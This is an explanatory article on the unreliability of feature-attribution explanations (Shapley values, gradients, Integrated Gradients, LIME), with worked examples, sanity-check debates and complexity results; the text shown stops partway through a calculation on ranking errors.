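# Why feature-attribution explanations of machine-learning models are unreliable

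## What a feature attribution claims about a model

A feature attribution is a list of scores that divides a single prediction among the model's inputs. If a bank's model turns down a loan application, the attribution gives a number each for the applicant's income, existing debt and time in the current job, and each number represents that input's share in the result. People want such lists because the most accurate models are often the hardest to understand. A deep neural network or a large ensemble of decision trees has no short formula that a loan officer could check. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) suggests that doctors, too, might want to see which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey drawing on 105 works, calls attribution one of the main interfaces between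 complex models and the people who use them.

### Dividing up a prediction

Here, a model is a function $f$ that takes a list of features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and returns one number, such as a credit score or the probability that a photograph shows a dog. A feature is one input variable, such as an income, a pixel or a word.

Take a toy lender whose model is

$$f = 500 + 2 \cdot \text{income} - 3 \cdot \text{debt},$$

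with both features in thousands of dollars. An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 20 gets 540 points. Why 540? The question is incomplete as it stands. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, point out that asking how far each feature is responsible for an output makes sense only after someone has specified what the input should have been instead. That alternative is the baseline. It can be one reference input, written $x'$, or an average over many.

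Suppose the baseline is the average applicant, with an income of 40, a debt of 10 and a score of 550. Our applicant scores 10 points lower. Because the model is a plain sum, this difference splits into $2 \times 10 = +20$ for the extra income and $-3 \times 10 = -30$ for the extra debt. If the bank instead compares the applicant with a typical successful one, whose income is 60, debt is 10 and score is 590, debt still gets $-30$ but income gets $-20$. Income now counts against the applicant, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. Both attributions are correct, but they describe different comparisons, so an attribution is incomplete unless it states its baseline.

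People assign blame to a cause by imagining what would have happened without it, and Sundararajan and colleagues defend the baseline on those grounds. A neural network has no built-in way to represent an absent input, so some particular input has to stand for absence. For image recognition, they suggest a black image. Other common choices are a list of zeros, the mean of the data and a sample of real inputs, and nothing in the model determines which is right.

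The two loan attributions share a property, completeness: the scores sum to the prediction minus the baseline prediction. With $\phi_i$ for the score of feature $i$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

In the first comparison $20 - 30 = 540 - 550$, and in the second $-20 - 30 = 540 - 590$. The literature on Shapley values calls this property "efficiency", and "local accuracy" is closely related. Completeness gives the scores a unit. A score of $-30$ means thirty points off the credit score, which a reader can compare with the forty points that separate two grades of loan. Sundararajan and colleagues note that completeness matters most when the number itself has consequences, as when a model sets an insurance premium. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions."

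Completeness is still a weak constraint, because it fixes only the sum of the scores. Scores of $+1000$ for income and $-1010$ for debt would also satisfy it. Every method therefore needs a further rule for dividing the total among the features.

### The Shapley value, worked by hand

In the toy lender's model the rule was obvious, since a thousand dollars of income adds two points whatever the debt. Most models that need explaining contain interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The smallest useful example has two features that are either 0 or 1:

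$$f = 2a + b + ab.$$

Let $a = 1$ mean that the applicant owns a home and $b = 1$ that someone has guaranteed the loan. The applicant has both, and the baseline has neither. The model outputs 0 with neither feature, 2 with the home alone, 1 with the guarantor alone and 4 with both, so there are 4 points to divide between the two features. Two points plainly belong to the home and one to the guarantor, but the fourth appears only when both are present.

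One could add the features one at a time and credit each with the points it adds. If the home comes first, it adds 2 points and the guarantor then adds the other 2. If the guarantor comes first, it adds 1 point and the home adds 3. The credit depends on the order, which is arbitrary. The Shapley value therefore averages each feature's credit over all orders. The home gets $(2 + 3)/2 = 2.5$ and the guarantor gets $(2 + 1)/2 = 1.5$. The two sum to 4, as completeness requires.

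The economist and mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the rule in the early 1950s for games in which players form coalitions and must share what they win. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random." For a model the players are features, and the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

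Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, $S$ runs over every set of features that excludes $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The value function $v$ defines what the model outputs when only the features in $S$ are known. The term in brackets is the change in $v$ when feature $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of all the features.

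With two features both fractions equal $\tfrac{1}{2}$, and the formula reproduces the hand calculation:

$$\phi_a = \tfrac{1}{2}(2 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(4 - 1) = 2.5, \qquad \phi_b = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(4 - 2) = 1.5.$$

Completeness holds for any number of features. Within a single order, each rise starts where the previous one ended, so the rises sum to the full prediction minus the baseline prediction. Every order's list of rises has this same sum, so the average of the lists does too.

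Each feature got half of the disputed fourth point. This equal split is a convention, but a well-supported one. Shapley proved in 1953 that his formula is the only one that meets four conditions: the scores are complete, features that are interchangeable in $v$ get equal scores, a feature that never changes $v$ gets zero, and when two value functions are added together, their scores add too. Others had already used Shapley values to explain predictions, but *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made the practice standard with SHAP, a family of methods and software. The paper showed that six existing explanation methods share one additive form, a constant plus one score per feature. It also proved that Shapley values are the only scores of this form that match the prediction, give missing features zero and never fall when a model changes to rely more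 on the feature being scored.

All of these guarantees concern $v$, and defining $v$ requires a choice. Most models cannot run with income missing, so someone must decide what "only the guarantor is known" means. In the example, an absent feature took its baseline value of zero. SHAP usually fills the gaps from background data, a sample of other inputs. Researchers have long disputed whether the filled-in values should ignore the known ones (marginal Shapley values) or be plausible alongside them (conditional Shapley values), and the uniqueness proof does not settle the question.

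The three main alternatives to Shapley values are gradient scores, Integrated Gradients and LIME. A gradient score is the slope of the output with respect to a feature, measured at the input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed it for every pixel of a photograph in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* to find where the smallest change would move the output most. Integrated Gradients, developed by Sundararajan and colleagues, adds up such slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple model to those predictions, giving more weight to copies closer to the original.

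On the home-and-guarantor example, Integrated Gradients happens to give 2.5 and 1.5 again, while the plain slopes are 3 and 2, which sum to 5 and so violate completeness. The methods differ more on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods across four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation).

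### Three questions a reader may have in mind

Go back to the toy lender and the score of $+20$ for ten thousand dollars of extra income. A reader could take that number as the answer to any of these:

1. The input question: how does the model's output change if someone changes the income figure in the file and nothing else?
2. The knock-on question: how does the output change if the applicant's actual income changes, and other features change as a result?
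3. The outcome question: how does a change in actual income affect whether the applicant repays?

Telling them apart requires some terms from the study of causation. A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to each one it directly affects, with no loops. Each variable also has a rule that computes its value from its direct causes and some random noise.

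Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a small example about a blood test. A patient has diabetes ($Y = 1$) with probability 0.15, and has unwisely eaten breakfast. The glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast (60 on average, with a standard deviation of 25) and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. The graph has two arrows, one from breakfast to glucose and one from diabetes to glucose.

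An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) treats it as a substitution: cross out the variable's own rule, write a constant in its place, and delete every arrow that points into it. The notation, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is $do(G = 140)$. Observing that $G = 140$ is another matter. It means picking out the patients whose reading came to 140 in the ordinary way, and since diabetes pushes readings up, such patients are more likely than others to have it. With Martin and Haufe's numbers,

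$$P(Y = 1 \mid G = 140) \approx 0.61, \qquad P(Y = 1 \mid do(G = 140)) = 0.15.$$

A high reading is good evidence of diabetes. Tampering with the meter until it shows 140 gives nobody the disease.

The input question is also about an intervention, but one inside the computer. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's true features from the values fed into the algorithm. Those inputs cause the output by construction, so an analyst can answer the input question without knowing anything about the world. For the toy lender the answer is exactly $+20$. This is the right question for finding out what a model relies on, and attributions have helped answer it. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It classified 94% of unseen posts correctly, but it had learned to rely on words in the headers. LIME's scores for one post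 highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no bearing on either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

To answer the knock-on question, the analyst needs a causal graph of the features. Suppose that people in this applicant's position pay off $500 of debt for every extra $1,000 of income. A $10,000 rise in income then lowers debt by $5,000, and the credit score rises by $20 + 15 = 35$ points. The 20 points are what *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) calls a direct effect, and the 15 points from the lower debt are an indirect effect. The indirect effect depends on a fact about households that is not in $f$, so probing the model cannot reveal it.

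The outcome question doesn't involve the model's prediction $\hat{Y} = f(X)$. The quantity of interest is $P(Y \mid do(\text{income} = 60))$, where $Y$ now stands for repayment. An action can change the prediction without changing the outcome. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) mentions applicants who open dummy credit-card accounts, which raises their credit scores without changing their ability to repay. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that screens visitors with a model that predicts Covid infection partly from symptoms. A visitor who takes cough drops may pass the screening but is just as infectious as before.

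Which question matters depends on who is asking. König and colleagues distinguish between someone contesting a decision, who needs an explanation that is true to the model even if the model is bad, and someone seeking a better decision, who needs advice that is true to the world. An ordinary attribution comes from the model and a set of reference inputs, so of the three questions it can answer only the input question, and only relative to the baseline. But the scores aren't labeled this way, and it is natural to read "income contributed +20" as a claim about earning more. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this mistake with a stock example, a model that predicts drownings from ice-cream sales. Raising the sales figure raises the forecast, though ice cream doesn't cause drownings.

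Attributions go wrong in three broad ways. First, the software's approximation may differ noticeably from the quantity its formula defines, or the formula may define something other than what the reader supposes. Second, someone can manipulate the explanation by altering an input or a model while keeping the predictions nearly the same. Third, a feature can score highly without having a real effect in the world.

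## How gradient-based methods compute importance and where they go wrong

Gradient-based methods score each feature using the slope of the model's output with respect to that feature, which can be computed quickly. Training software already works backwards through a neural network to find how the output depends on every weight. The same backward pass gives the slope for every input, so one pass can score all the pixels of a photograph. But a slope describes the effect of a tiny change at a single point, while a feature's share in a prediction depends on the whole distance from the baseline to the input. Most of the problems with these methods come from this mismatch or from attempts to fix it.

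### The plain gradient and saturation

The simplest score for feature $i$ is the slope at the input itself:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

For the toy lender, the slopes are the model's coefficients, 2 and $-3$. Multiplying each slope by its feature's distance from the baseline gives that feature's contribution.

Curved models are another matter. Take

$$f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}, \qquad f'(x) = 5e^{-5x},$$

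which could stand for a classifier's confidence that a scan shows a tumour, given an amount $x$ of suspicious tissue. The output climbs steeply from 0 and then flattens out. At $x = 1$ it has risen by 0.993, almost to its ceiling, but the slope has dropped from 5 to 0.034. Anyone who reads the slope as importance will conclude that the tissue hardly matters, although without it the output would be zero. This is saturation.

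Saturation can also reverse the ranking of two features. If a second feature $z$ contributes $0.1z$ and $z = 1$, its slope of 0.1 is three times the slope for $x$, but its contribution is only a tenth as large. Classifier probabilities also flatten near 0 and 1, so a model's most confident predictions tend to have the smallest slopes. Taking the slope of the raw class score, before its conversion to a probability, avoids that flattening but not any saturation inside the network.

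### Multiplying by the input, and averaging out noise

One popular variant multiplies each slope by the value of the input:

$$\phi_i = x_i \,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

For the lender's applicant, this gives $50 \times 2 = 100$ for income and $20 \times (-3) = -60$ for debt. These sum to 40, the difference between the applicant's 540 points and the 500 points of someone with no income and no debt. So the method has an implicit baseline of zero, and on a linear model it satisfies completeness. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) write in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this product can address saturation. It does not do so on the curve above, since $1 \times 0.034$ is still 0.034.

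Multiplying the slopes by the input also affects saliency maps, which are images that show one score per pixel. The outlines of the original photograph show through in the map, whatever the slopes are. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the slopes with random numbers and found that the input's structure still dominated the result, especially when most of the input's pixels were zero.

SmoothGrad is a remedy for a separate problem, noise. Many deep networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is a patchwork of flat pieces. Within a piece the slope is constant, and at each border it jumps. Deep networks have so many pieces that two nearly identical photographs can have very different slopes. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network*,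 note that the gradients of ReLU networks statistically resemble a noise process. A small ripple is enough to see why this matters. Add $0.001\sin(1000x)$ to the saturating curve. The output moves by at most 0.001, which nobody would notice, but the slope now swings up and down by as much as 1, about thirty times the slope that was there before. (The same jumpiness makes gradient explanations easy to manipulate.)

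SmoothGrad makes $N$ copies of the input, adds random noise $g_k$ to each, and averages the explanations:

$$\phi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \nabla f(x + g_k), \qquad g_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

With a noise level of $\sigma = 0.2$, SmoothGrad averages out almost all of the ripple but does not remove the saturation. The average slope around $x = 1$ is about 0.056 instead of 0.034, even though the output has risen by 0.993. SmoothGrad gives a steadier estimate of the local slope, which is still the wrong quantity to measure.

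### Integrated Gradients and its arithmetic

Integrated Gradients goes after saturation directly. It averages the slopes along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, and multiplies each feature's average by the distance that the feature has travelled:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The number $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the input. On the saturating curve, with a baseline of 0, the score is 0.993 because the average now includes the steep early slopes as well as the flat late ones. In the home-and-guarantor model $2a + b + ab$, the slope for the home is $2 + b$. As $b$ rises from 0 to 1 along the line, that slope averages 2.5, which is the home's score.

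Completeness follows from the chain rule. At each point on the line, the output changes at a rate found by multiplying each feature's distance by its slope and adding the products. Integrating this rate over the whole line gives the total change in the output, $f(x) - f(x')$.

That holds for the exact integral. Nobody has an exact integral for a real network, so the software evaluates the slopes at a finite number of points. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, describe the usual practice for images as a black baseline and a Riemann sum, which replaces the integral with an average over sampled points. If the software cuts the line into $m$ equal steps and takes the slope at the far end of each, the score for the saturating curve is

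$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} 5e^{-5k/m}.$$

The true answer is 0.993. The sums come out as follows, with the slope taken either at the end or in the middle of each step:

| Steps | Right endpoints | Missing | Midpoints | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.034 | 0.960 | 0.410 | 0.583 |
| 5 | 0.578 | 0.415 | 0.953 | 0.040 |
| 50 | 0.944 | 0.049 | 0.993 | less than 0.001 |

With one step, the right-endpoint sum is gradient times input. With 50 steps it still loses about 5% of the score, and getting within 1% takes about 250 steps. A midpoint sum with 5 steps is more accurate than a right-endpoint sum with 50. Two people who both report "Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline" can therefore publish different numbers for the same model and input if they used different sums or step counts.

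Completeness provides a check on the calculation, because the scores must add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the input and on the baseline. Computing those two outputs takes very little compute. Here the scores add up to 0.944 and the difference is 0.993, so the approximation needs more steps. The same check can catch mistakes in a formula. For a linear model with weights $w$, Adebayo and colleagues give the Integrated Gradients score as $(x - x')\,w/2$. For the toy lender, this gives scores of $+10$ and $-15$, which total $-5$, but the applicant scores 10 points below the average. The factor of one half is a mistake, though their conclusions don't depend on it.

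Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because errors in the individual scores can cancel. Consider the model $f(a, b) = g(a) - g(b)$, where $g$ is the saturating curve, at the input $(1, 1)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$. The correct scores are $+0.993$ and $-0.993$, but a one-step sum gives $+0.034$ and $-0.034$. These add up to zero, which is exactly how much the model's output changes, so the scores pass the check despite being about thirty times too small. In a network with thousands of inputs, errors can cancel in many more ways. A safer test is to double the number of steps and see whether the individual scores change.

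### The baseline and the path

Even when the integral is computed exactly, the score depends on the chosen baseline, and completeness doesn't determine which baseline to use because it holds for all of them. For the saturating curve, moving the baseline from 0 to 0.5 lowers the score at $x = 1$ from 0.993 to 0.075, and moving it to 2 makes the score slightly negative.

In images, the choice of baseline determines which pixels Integrated Gradients ignores. The formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, so a feature that equals its baseline value scores zero regardless of how the model uses it. Against a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero. If a digit recogniser tells a 3 from an 8 by the dark gaps on the left-hand side of the 3, those gaps score zero even though they decide the prediction. With a white baseline, the white strokes would score zero instead. Sarpong and Commey add a blurred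 copy of the image to the usual baselines, and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

The choice of path also affects the scores. If the home-and-guarantor calculation first raises $a$ from 0 to 1 and then raises $b$, the scores are 2 and 2 instead of 2.5 and 1.5. Researchers have proposed paths that adapt to the model, gradually bring a blurred image into focus, or follow a generative model. The exact integral along any of these paths satisfies completeness.

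What makes the path more than a matter of taste is that it runs through inputs that don't exist. Consider two yes-or-no features and the model

$$f(a, c) = a + c\,a(1 - a).$$

When $a$ is 0 or 1, the second term vanishes, so on every real input the output is just $a$ and $c$ has no effect. But Integrated Gradients moves from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ through points such as $(0.5, 0.5)$, where $c$ does affect the output. The slope for $c$ along this line is $\alpha(1 - \alpha)$, which averages $\tfrac{1}{6}$, so $c$ gets a score of $\tfrac{1}{6}$ and $a$ gets $\tfrac{5}{6}$. These scores are exact and sum to 1, as they should, but $c$ gets credit even though it never changes a real prediction.

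### Tests on models with a known answer

A common way to look for a leak in a real model is to compare the attribution with a region that a person has marked as relevant. Cedro and Chlebus did this for 11 vision models with 6.9 to 302.8 million parameters. They used five attribution methods, including the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, and three image collections in which masks marked the animal or the diseased tissue. In most comparisons, the larger models' attributions matched the masks no better than the smaller models' did, and some models predicted well while their attributions fell almost entirely outside the marked regions. An attribution outside the marked region may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the model relies on something else in the picture.

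Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, removed the ambiguity by setting the weights of graph neural networks by hand. These networks treat atoms as nodes and bonds as links, and pass messages between neighbours. Each model was built to detect only one of 14 chemical motifs, such as a particular chain of carbon, nitrogen and oxygen atoms, and the models made no errors on millions of molecules from the PubChem database. Because the rule inside each model is known, the atoms that deserve credit are known too, and any wrong attribution comes from the method. Setting an atom's features to zero effectively removes it, so even the zero baseline has a clear meaning here.

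The last step of each model decides whether any atom carries the motif's complete signature. Matuszek and colleagues built this step in two ways. The first takes the largest value over all atoms. The second combines the atoms through products and caps the output at 1. Both versions classify the molecules correctly, but their attributions differ sharply. The scores below are AUROCs averaged over the 14 models. AUROC is the chance that a random motif atom ranks above a random other atom. A score of 1 is perfect, and random guessing would give 0.5.

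| Method | Largest value | Capped output |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |

Saturation causes the collapse to 0.500. When the motif is present, the capped output is 1, every slope is zero and all atoms tie. Integrated Gradients starts from an empty molecule, where the output is 0, so its path includes the rise to 1, where the slopes are not zero. The version that takes the largest value has a milder fault. If a molecule contains the motif twice, only one copy has nonzero slopes, so the other is assigned no importance. Sampled Shapley values, which use the model's outputs rather than its slopes, scored 0.987 and 0.989.

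An average of 0.999 still left some errors, which Matuszek and colleagues traced through the weights. For one motif, Integrated Gradients ranked the atoms imperfectly on 173 of 1,137 molecules. The model for that motif contains a unit that detects a nitrogen atom with at least four carbon neighbours. It adds up one message from each carbon, subtracts 3 and outputs the result if it is positive. Each message is a product of three numbers, one each for the carbon, the nitrogen and the bond, and in a real molecule all three equal 1. At fraction $\alpha$ of the path all three equal $\alpha$, so the unit outputs

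$$\max(0,\; 4\alpha^3 - 3).$$

This stays at zero until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.91 and then rises steeply. Beyond that point, strengthening any of the four carbons slightly raises the final output, even if the carbon is outside the motif. In one molecule, the slope for such a carbon spiked around $\alpha = 0.98$, and the carbon scored higher than two of the motif's atoms. Yet the model recognises the motif in the real molecule with or without that carbon. As with the feature $c$ above, this is not a rounding error, and using more steps would not remove it.

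Matuszek and colleagues then deliberately made the leak worse. They rebuilt the detector for one small motif with four extra layers that only pass signals along, provided that an atom has a neighbour. The original and rebuilt models give identical predictions on real molecules. Integrated Gradients ranked the atoms perfectly on every test molecule for the original model, but on only 7.60% of them for the rebuilt one. One advantage claimed for Integrated Gradients is implementation invariance, the guarantee that two models which compute the same function get the same attributions. The guarantee holds, but it requires the models to agree on every conceivable input, including molecules whose atoms are present at 98% strength, and not just on real molecules.

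Another model used a more conventional type of layer and detected whether a molecule contained both fluorine and a carbon–oxygen double bond. Integrated Gradients did not produce a perfect ranking for any of 9,999 molecules, and its mean AUROC was 0.708. The black-pixel problem was part of the cause. The model represented oxygen internally as a list of zeros, exactly like a missing atom, so the oxygen it needed for a positive answer received an attribution of zero. These are all constructed cases, and Matuszek and colleagues stress that they do not show how often trained networks leak in this way.

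### The randomisation tests and the dispute over them

In 2018, before anyone had models for which the correct explanation was known, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a minimum standard that didn't require such models: an explanation of a model should change when the model does. They turned this into two tests.

The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputes the saliency map at each stage. If the map stays the same, it cannot depend on anything the network learned. The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network performs no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map for a CT scan looked the same after the network was trained on randomly assigned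 diagnoses, it could hardly explain the relation between scan and diagnosis. Adebayo and colleagues ran the tests on Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

The plain gradient passed, as did GradCAM, which weights the feature maps of the network's last convolutional layer by their slopes. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that sets negative values to zero on the way back through each ReLU unit, failed. Its sharp, attractive maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. Its combination with GradCAM also failed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, notes that these methods had done very well on other measures of quality. Their maps looked like the output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that uses no model.

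Integrated Gradients and gradient times input fell in between. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after several blocks of the network had become random, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute value of their scores stayed similar. But the signs of the scores were scrambled almost immediately, and the rank correlation dropped to zero when signs were included.

In *A Note About*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) responded to an earlier workshop version of the work and defended Integrated Gradients, which they had helped invent. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black, and against a black baseline they all score zero for any network. These shared zeros inflate a rank correlation. For example, two lists of random positive numbers have a correlation above 0.8 if the same half of their entries are set to zero. When Sundararajan and Taly left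 out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomized. They could explain the remaining correlation too, since two sets of random numbers multiplied by the same digit correlate at 0.42. They added that none of this showed the method to be trustworthy. Their analysis also doesn't help a person who judges the map by eye and sees a bird in it.

The choice of task mattered as much as the statistics. If an image shows a single digit or one centred object, even a network with random weights may respond mostly to the object, so its map will look much like a correct map for the trained network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed tasks without this overlap. In one, each image contained two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first determined the label. The maps for the trained network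 highlighted only the espresso, while those for the random network covered both. This held for the plain gradient and for Guided Backpropagation, the method that had failed in 2018. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reported that every method it tried on images was sensitive to randomizing the weights, as long as the method didn't modify the gradients during backpropagation.

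Binder and colleagues raised two deeper problems with the test. First, a method scores higher the less similar its maps are before and after randomisation, and unrelated noise is the least similar of all. A method that output random dots would therefore get a top score, and the noise in plain gradient maps raises their score for the same reason. Second, randomising a network from the top down leaves its lower layers intact for most of the test. Features that these layers filter out stay irrelevant, strong signals from these layers continue to dominate the output, and in networks with shortcut connections between layers the output itself may barely change. A faithful map should then stay partly the same, which lowers its score.

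Binder and colleagues also compared the test with occlusion, which blurs the regions that a map ranks highest and measures how far the prediction falls. On 1,000 photographs, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of the 2018 order. Occlusion is also an imperfect test, because it creates strange images and its result depends on how one blurs them. Several of these critics had developed layer-wise relevance propagation, which also did poorly in the randomisation test, but their argument about noise is mathematical and anyone can check it.

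*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024), by a team that overlaps with Binder's, proposes the two newest repairs to the randomisation test. The first averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing maps. This removed some of the gradient-based methods' advantage and slightly narrowed the gap between the best and worst methods, from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The second randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more disordered the map becomes, so it needs no similarity score. None of the ten methods compared this way did best on every task.

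The critics accept the original premise that an explanation has to depend on the model, but they have undermined the use of the test to rank methods, or to discard one for good after it fails on a single kind of image. Binder and colleagues would keep the test as a yes-or-no check for whether the explanation responds to the weights at all, though even random dots pass that check.

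## How Shapley values are estimated and how large the errors are

Saturation and noisy gradients do not affect Shapley values, but computing Shapley values exactly can take too many runs of the model. The formula requires evaluating the value function $v$ on every set of features, and $n$ features form $2^n$ sets, called coalitions. Ten features give 1,024 coalitions, 20 give about a million and 30 give more than a billion. Each coalition can need many runs of the model. If the software fills in the missing features from 100 rows of background data, explaining one prediction from 20 features exactly takes over 100 million runs.

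An analyst who can only query the model must evaluate every coalition to compute exact Shapley values, because the values depend on $v$ for each one. Software therefore either uses the model's internal structure or estimates the values from a sample of coalitions.

### Which models allow fast exact scores

When the features are independent, the marginal and conditional versions of Shapley values are identical. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that computing the Shapley values is then essentially as hard as computing the model's average output. Half of the proof follows from completeness, because subtracting the sum of the Shapley values from the prediction gives the average.

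Shapley values can be computed from the model's average outputs. When each of the $n$ features is either 0 or 1, and all of them are 1 in the input being explained, we can raise every feature's probability of being 1 by an amount that depends on a number $z$. The model's average output, multiplied by $(1+z)^n$, is a polynomial in $z$. Its coefficients are the total values of all coalitions of size 0, 1, 2 and so on. Averages at $n+1$ different values of $z$ determine all the coefficients, and the Shapley values follow from totals of this kind.

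The averages are easy to compute for some models. For a linear regression, we can insert the average of each feature, and each feature's score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, as with the toy lender. A decision tree applies a series of tests and ends at a leaf that holds the output. If the features are independent, the probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities of the branches leading to it, so the average is a short sum over the leaves.

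Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that exact Shapley values are #P-hard to compute for logistic regression, even with independent features. Logistic regression adds up weighted features and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve. If the weights are very large, the curve becomes almost a step, and the average output is then the share of feature combinations whose weighted sum exceeds a threshold. Finding that share is like counting the ways to pack a suitcase without exceeding an airline's weight limit. The class #P consists of problems of counting solutions when each proposed solution is easy to check. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for everything in the class, where "fast" means that the running time grows as a power of $n$ rather than exponentially. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The result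 concerns exact answers in the worst case, so a particular logistic regression may still be easy, and a good estimate may take little computation.

Real features are rarely independent, so the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values matters. TreeSHAP, an algorithm in the SHAP software, uses the structure of decision trees to avoid listing coalitions. One variant computes marginal Shapley values from background data, and another, which follows the paths through the tree, is meant to compute conditional ones. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that the published algorithm does not always compute the conditional values correctly, and that no fast, exact fix exists for a distribution taken directly from a data set unless all #P problems can be solved quickly. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) report in *shapr* that the path-following variant is often severely biased in practice.

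*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows which versions of Shapley values are tractable for which models. In the simplified summary below, "hard" means that a fast exact method would also solve problems with no known fast method.

| Model | Single-baseline and marginal Shapley values | Conditional Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, ensembles that add or average trees | Fast | Fast with independent features, hard on a real data set |
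| Tree ensembles that take a majority vote | Hard | Hard |
| Neural networks | Hard | Hard |

When a forest averages its trees' outputs, its Shapley values are the averages of theirs. This doesn't generally hold when the trees vote, so two forests made of identical trees can fall in different rows. For the models in the top row, the marginal version is fast to compute even when features depend on one another, because it is an average of single-baseline calculations, one for each row of background data. Marzouk and colleagues extended this result to hidden Markov models, a richer family of distributions in which unseen states link the features.

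*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) shows that estimation also has limits for rules such as "approve if the applicant has a home and a guarantor, or savings and a job". Under standard assumptions, no fast randomised method can estimate the scores for all such rules to within a chosen percentage, even if each alternative has at most two conditions, and no fast method can always decide which of two features has the higher score. Random sampling can still keep the absolute error small, since the outputs of these rules lie between 0 and 1. But a small absolute error can be a large percentage of a score close to zero, and it can reverse the order of two nearly equal scores.

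### Random orders and unreliable rankings

The simplest estimation method, permutation sampling, averages each feature's contribution over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. Each order gives one contribution per feature. With 20 features, 100 orders take about 1,900 evaluations of $v$, compared with about a million for the exact values. The estimate is right on average, and its standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders, so halving the error takes four times as many orders.

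Near-ties show how much accuracy a ranking demands. Suppose that two features have true Shapley values of 0.10 and 0.08, and that their contributions vary from order to order with a standard deviation of 0.2. The software averages 100 independent contributions for each feature. Each average has a standard error of $0.2/\sqrt{100} = 0.02$, and the difference between them has a standard error of $0.02\sqrt{2} \approx 0.028$. The true difference is only 0.02, so

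$$P(\text{wrong order}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.02}{0.028}\right) \approx 0.24,$$

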